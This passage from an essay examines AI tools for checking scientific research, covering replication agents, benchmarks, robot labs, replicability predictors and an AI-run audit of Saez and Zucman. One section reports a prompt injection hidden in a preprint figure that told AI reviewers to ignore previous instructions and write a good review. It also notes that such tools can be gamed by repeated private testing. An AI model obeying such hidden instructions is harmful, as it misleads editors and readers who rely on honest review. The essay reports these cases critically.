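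On 26 October OpenAI announced more results, and this time it asked outside groups to examine some of them. One result, released with a Lean proof, disproves a widely believed hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Two of the scientists who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 are helping to lead the group examining the result, and they are good judges of whether the formal statement matches what they meant.

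OpenAI also claimed a proof that certain theories in particle physics are mathematically sound. It has not released the 1,147-page proof, and has left the decision whether to do so to a committee of five physicists. The committee is expected to include Michael Douglas of Harvard, who had welcomed the October manuscripts as the start of a new era. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that AI companies not choose particular people for early access. The group feared that the selection would be biased and that companies would use the experts' reputations to bolster their own. Douglas and his colleagues may well do a careful job, but nobody else can check their work until OpenAI releases the proof.

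### Computations

Most published research has no formal proof to check, but much of it rests on computer analysis that a machine could rerun. Abel Brodeur, whose replication games tested papers in economics and political science, led a randomised trial of AI in replication in 2024. The trial split 288 researchers into 103 teams. Some worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as an assistant, and some had to let ChatGPT lead with as little human guidance as possible.

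Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced published results about equally often, while the success rate of AI-led teams was 57 percentage points lower than that of human-only teams. Human-only teams also found about 0.7 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams. Perhaps people read code less closely when an assistant explains it to them, but the trial cannot confirm this. ChatGPT in 2024 was also far less capable of running a long analysis than current agents are. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 solved nearly every technical problem without help.

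*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a harder job, with 107 tasks drawn from 19 astrophysics papers with the help of the original authors. The agents received each paper's data and its text with the answers removed, but not the original code. An easy task was to count the stars in a catalogue that met four conditions. A hard one was to rebuild a program's method for calculating gravity between particles, which might take an expert weeks. Despite the benchmark's name, this is mostly reproduction, since the agents used the original data.

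The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 19.3 per cent on average. Ye and colleagues had picked papers they knew to be reproducible, so a wrong answer was nearly always the agent's fault. All five models tested came out in the first half of 2025, so the score is a poor guide to what agents can do now. But it shows why an agent needs to be good at reproducing papers before its failure to reproduce one is much evidence against the paper.

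Suppose that 90 of 100 published numbers are right, and that an agent never confirms a wrong one. The table shows how likely a number is to be wrong when the agent fails to confirm it.

| Right numbers that the agent can reproduce | Right numbers confirmed | Right numbers not confirmed | Wrong numbers not confirmed | Share of failures that point to a wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 17 | 73 | 10 | 12% |
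| 50% | 45 | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 90% | 81 | 9 | 10 | 53% |

An editor learns almost nothing from the weakest agent's failure alone, because 10 per cent of the numbers were wrong to begin with. Even with the best agent, nearly half the failures are false alarms. A success is far more informative, provided the agent could not see the published answer or find it online.

More recently, a company called Inherent trained an agent specifically to replicate research. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, describe the agent, Faraday, a fairly small model that plans experiments and directs OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 to write the code. They took 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science, and hid one results figure at a time. Faraday had an hour and a fraction of one graphics processor to run the experiment, usually on a smaller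 scale than the original, and draw the missing figure.

An AI judge compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and with GPT-5.5 working alone. Faraday did better on 73 per cent of tasks in machine learning, the field it had trained on. It also did better on 60 per cent of tasks from papers on AI for science, a field it had not trained on, where its average advantage was 6 per cent over Claude and 8 per cent over GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 now have stronger successors.

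These are the developers' own figures, and the judge was GPT-5.5, the same model that writes Faraday's code. But Falck and colleagues also compared the judge's ratings with 117 rankings from 20 researchers, who also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge had rated it higher.

Faraday's training may also make it less useful for finding mistakes. The judge scores each attempt on five criteria, including how closely the new figure resembles the published one and how well the attempt supports the paper's claim. Although Faraday cannot see the original figure and another criterion penalises cheating, the training still rewards agreement with the paper. This makes sense if nearly all the papers are right and the aim is to teach an agent to do research. But Becquerel also expected to see what Niewenglowski had reported, and a checker with that expectation may miss mistakes. Before anyone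 relied on Faraday as a checker, they would need to test whether it could tell sound papers from faulty ones when given a mixture of both.

In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli propose building automated reproduction into journals. An author's upload would start a series of agents. One would extract the paper's results, another would run the submitted code, a third would look for coding errors and odd data, and a fourth would try other reasonable analyses. Each part of the analysis would get a green, amber or red badge, which would go back to the authors and editors before publication.

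They estimate that a three-year trial would cost $10 million and cover 15,000 papers, or about $670 per paper, which is cheap compared with a new experiment. The third agent would address a real weakness, since Brodeur's human teams had found coding errors in about a quarter of papers. The system could not check whether the data were genuine, so it would probably have given a green badge to an invented dataset like the one MIT suspected, if the author's code had run.

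### Experiments

A machine that replicates an experiment has to handle real materials. Eve, a robot scientist built by Ross King and his colleagues, did this in a 2022 study of cancer biology. According to the University of Cambridge, software searched more than 12,000 papers on breast cancer for statements about how a drug changes the activity of a gene. The researchers selected 74 of these results, and two human teams used Eve to test them on two types of breast cancer cell.

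They found significant evidence that 43 of the results were repeatable, meaning that they appeared again under identical conditions. Only 22, or 30 per cent, held up when different scientists did the work under similar conditions. King warned that the other 52 were not necessarily wrong, because cells can behave differently from one laboratory to another. He also said that the most important difference was who did the experiment. Although the study used a robot, people still had to prepare the cells and set up the machine.

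Since Eve's work several years ago, companies have opened "cloud laboratories", where a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots carry them out. Instructions that a robot can follow leave less to habit and unspoken skill, so a second laboratory with the same equipment should find an experiment easier to repeat. But two laboratories that use the same robots and reagents may share the same faults. The A-Lab's robots mixed and heated powders as intended, and the dispute was about the software that identified the products.

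Automation also does little to speed up the natural processes that some checks depend on. A model can read a paper on a cancer drug in seconds, but the cells still need days to grow, and patients in a trial may need years of follow-up. For claims like these, AI will increase the number of checks mainly by helping people choose, plan and analyse them.

### Predicting without repeating

Checking would be much cheaper if software could read a paper and predict whether its findings would replicate. The US defence agency that paid for SCORE wanted such software. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports on the three AI systems that the programme produced. One simulated a betting market, and the others used features of the papers or the structure of their arguments. The systems learned to predict how human experts would rate a claim, and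 their scores were modestly similar to the experts' ratings overall, but the systems could not tell the claims that replicated from those that did not.

The Center for Open Science then set up a competition that anyone could enter. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round, in which ten teams received hundreds of past replication results as training data and estimated the chance that each of 132 new claims would replicate. The organisers scored each team by squaring the difference between each estimate and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and averaging the squares, so a lower score is better.

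Answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, and picking numbers at random scores about 0.33, where lower is better. All ten teams did better than random numbers, but none did better than a constant 50 per cent.

Some of the teams may have had useful information but been too confident about it. If a program gives every claim either an 80 or a 20 per cent chance and leans the right way 60 per cent of the time, it scores 0.28, worse than a constant estimate of 50 per cent. If it made the same calls at 60 and 40 per cent, it would score 0.24, better than the constant. An editor who trusted the teams' estimates would still have done worse than one who assumed that every claim had an even chance. The Center released the outcomes afterwards so that teams could improve their methods, and set 130 new claims for a second round.

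Authors can also try to directly influence AI reviewers, which read a manuscript and advise on whether to publish it. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in published research, found an instruction hidden in a figure in a preprint, in tiny letters of the same colour as the graph. It told any AI system to ignore its previous instructions and write a good review. The publisher of a biomechanics journal has retracted a paper over a hidden prompt.

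Hidden text is easy to remove once editors look for it, but AI tools for checking papers have other weaknesses. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, July 2026) describes problems with these tools more generally. Human referees can be fooled too, but a trick that works on one may not work on the next. If thousands of journals use the same model, authors can test a manuscript on it privately and revise until it passes.

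AI does better at narrow tasks whose answers someone can confirm, such as identifying invented references. The researchers who searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references used AI to distinguish them from real references that had, for example, a shortened title. Retraction Watch reports that the researchers found at least one invented reference in about one paper in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 458 in 2025.

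### The audit of Saez and Zucman

In late October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, the economist Tyler Cowen linked on his blog to an anonymous audit of research by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The two Berkeley economists are known for their estimates of how much income and wealth the richest Americans have and how little tax they pay. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes what followed.

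The anonymous author had asked two AI agents, one based on Claude and the other on ChatGPT, to repeat the analysis in several of the economists' papers. A third agent checked the results. The audit reported a number of problems with the research in summary form, but the author released neither the data nor the code behind the audit. Elon Musk then helped spread Cowen's post.

Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job and compared Cowen to the "merchants of doubt" who had denied the dangers of smoking. He also brought up Cowen's connection to the investor Peter Thiel. More usefully, he replied that his and Saez's data and code are public, and that other researchers have examined the work in journals and at conferences for years. "This is how science operates," he wrote. That fairly describes the work's history, but it does not show that the audit was wrong, because referees rarely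 rerun an analysis and an error can go unnoticed through many conferences.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. saw the episode as an early sign of a "replication revolution", because checking published research has become far easier. He had used Claude to repeat and extend an analysis from a paper he published in 1999, and found that the work still needed expert judgement that AI could not replace. He also thought that replicators must let others replicate their work, and that the audit could be ignored because its anonymous author had not done so.

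Shreeharsh Kelkar, also at Berkeley, is much less hopeful. He thinks cheap audits could help if critics and authors cooperate. If they are opponents, he expects an endless supply of papers and replications in which everything gets lost, unless scientists change how they publish. In his view, nobody gained anything from this dispute.

Both predictions seem plausible, and simple arithmetic explains part of Kelkar's worry. Suppose an analysis has 1,000 steps, of which five are wrong. An agent that catches four of the five and wrongly objects to 2 per cent of the others will list 24 problems, of which 20 are false alarms. The agent may produce the list overnight, but the authors may need a day for each item. If they ignore the list, they leave four real errors in place. If critics can produce a new list every week, the authors will never finish answering.

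Pielke's rule would help because it makes critics do some of this work. With the code, a reader could run the disputed step and see whether the number changed. They could also tell a mistake, such as a duplicated row, from a debatable choice, such as how to divide income that never appears on tax returns. Economists have argued with Saez and Zucman about choices of that kind for years.

The audit sensibly used models from two companies, since two copies of one model may make the same mistake. It is unclear how much this helped, because the models probably learned from much of the same text and may both misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Researchers could find out by planting known errors in a copy of the analysis and counting how many each agent catches and how often both miss the same one. Chadwick ran a similar test in Vienna when he cut off the alpha particles without telling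 the people counting flashes.

Authors also need a chance to answer before an accusation spreads. SCORE's teams invited original authors to comment on their plans, and Brodeur and Barbarioli would send their badges to authors before publication. Saez and Zucman apparently had to respond to an anonymous critic in public, days before an election. Longino's duties apply to critics as well as authors, so a critic who publishes machine-made objections should be willing to withdraw any that prove wrong, but an anonymous critic has no reputation to lose by refusing.

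### Using a tool for the wrong purpose

Even an accurate tool can mislead people who use it for something it was not built to do. The philosopher Carole Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, calls this "inference by false ascent". People take a measure designed for one purpose, describe it in more abstract terms, and then use it for other purposes that the description seems to cover. Her example is the journal impact factor, which is based on how often researchers cite a journal's articles. It began as a way to help librarians choose subscriptions, but people came to describe it as a measure of "scientific impact" and then used it to judge individual papers and researchers.

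Lee thinks the same thing has happened with a program that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi published in 2020. They trained it on 96 psychology studies from the Open Science Collaboration's project, and it correctly predicted 65 to 78 per cent of later replication results, depending on the version. For training, they counted a study as a success if the replicators had judged it one, which nearly always meant that the replication gave a significant result in the same direction.

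They then described the program as predicting "replicability" in general and suggested it could improve confidence in findings. Lee objects that these are different things. The replicators judged that only 39 per cent of the original studies had replicated, but 68 per cent did when the original and new data were pooled. A program trained on the first definition may be unreliable for someone who cares about the second.

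Pooling is a doubtful standard here, as it was for SCORE. But whichever definition is best, Lee's argument depends only on there being several that can disagree as widely as SCORE's did.

She also warns that people under pressure are more likely to misuse such tools. A funding agency with thousands of claims to assess may accept a "confidence score" without asking what the program learned to predict. These programs also need a lot of training data, so developers may choose whichever definition of success gives them the most examples.

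Building on Longino's account of criticism, Lee proposes that scientists treat an AI evaluation tool as one more claim to argue about, and ask how reliable it is for each purpose. This would not settle who decides which purposes are legitimate, and busy editors may not have time for the argument. But it gives editors a practical question to ask about each tool. A Lean proof guarantees the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. SCORE's systems learned to imitate expert opinion, so nobody should have expected them to be much better than the experts.

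The same could easily happen to the green badges that Brodeur and Barbarioli propose. They want US science agencies, by the third year of the trial, to require verification badges before extending grants or awarding new ones. A badge designed to show editors that the code gives the published numbers would then affect who gets money. Researchers would have a strong reason to prefer studies that earn green badges easily, and an agency might take green to mean that a finding is true. A label listing the checks and their results would be harder to misread than a colour.
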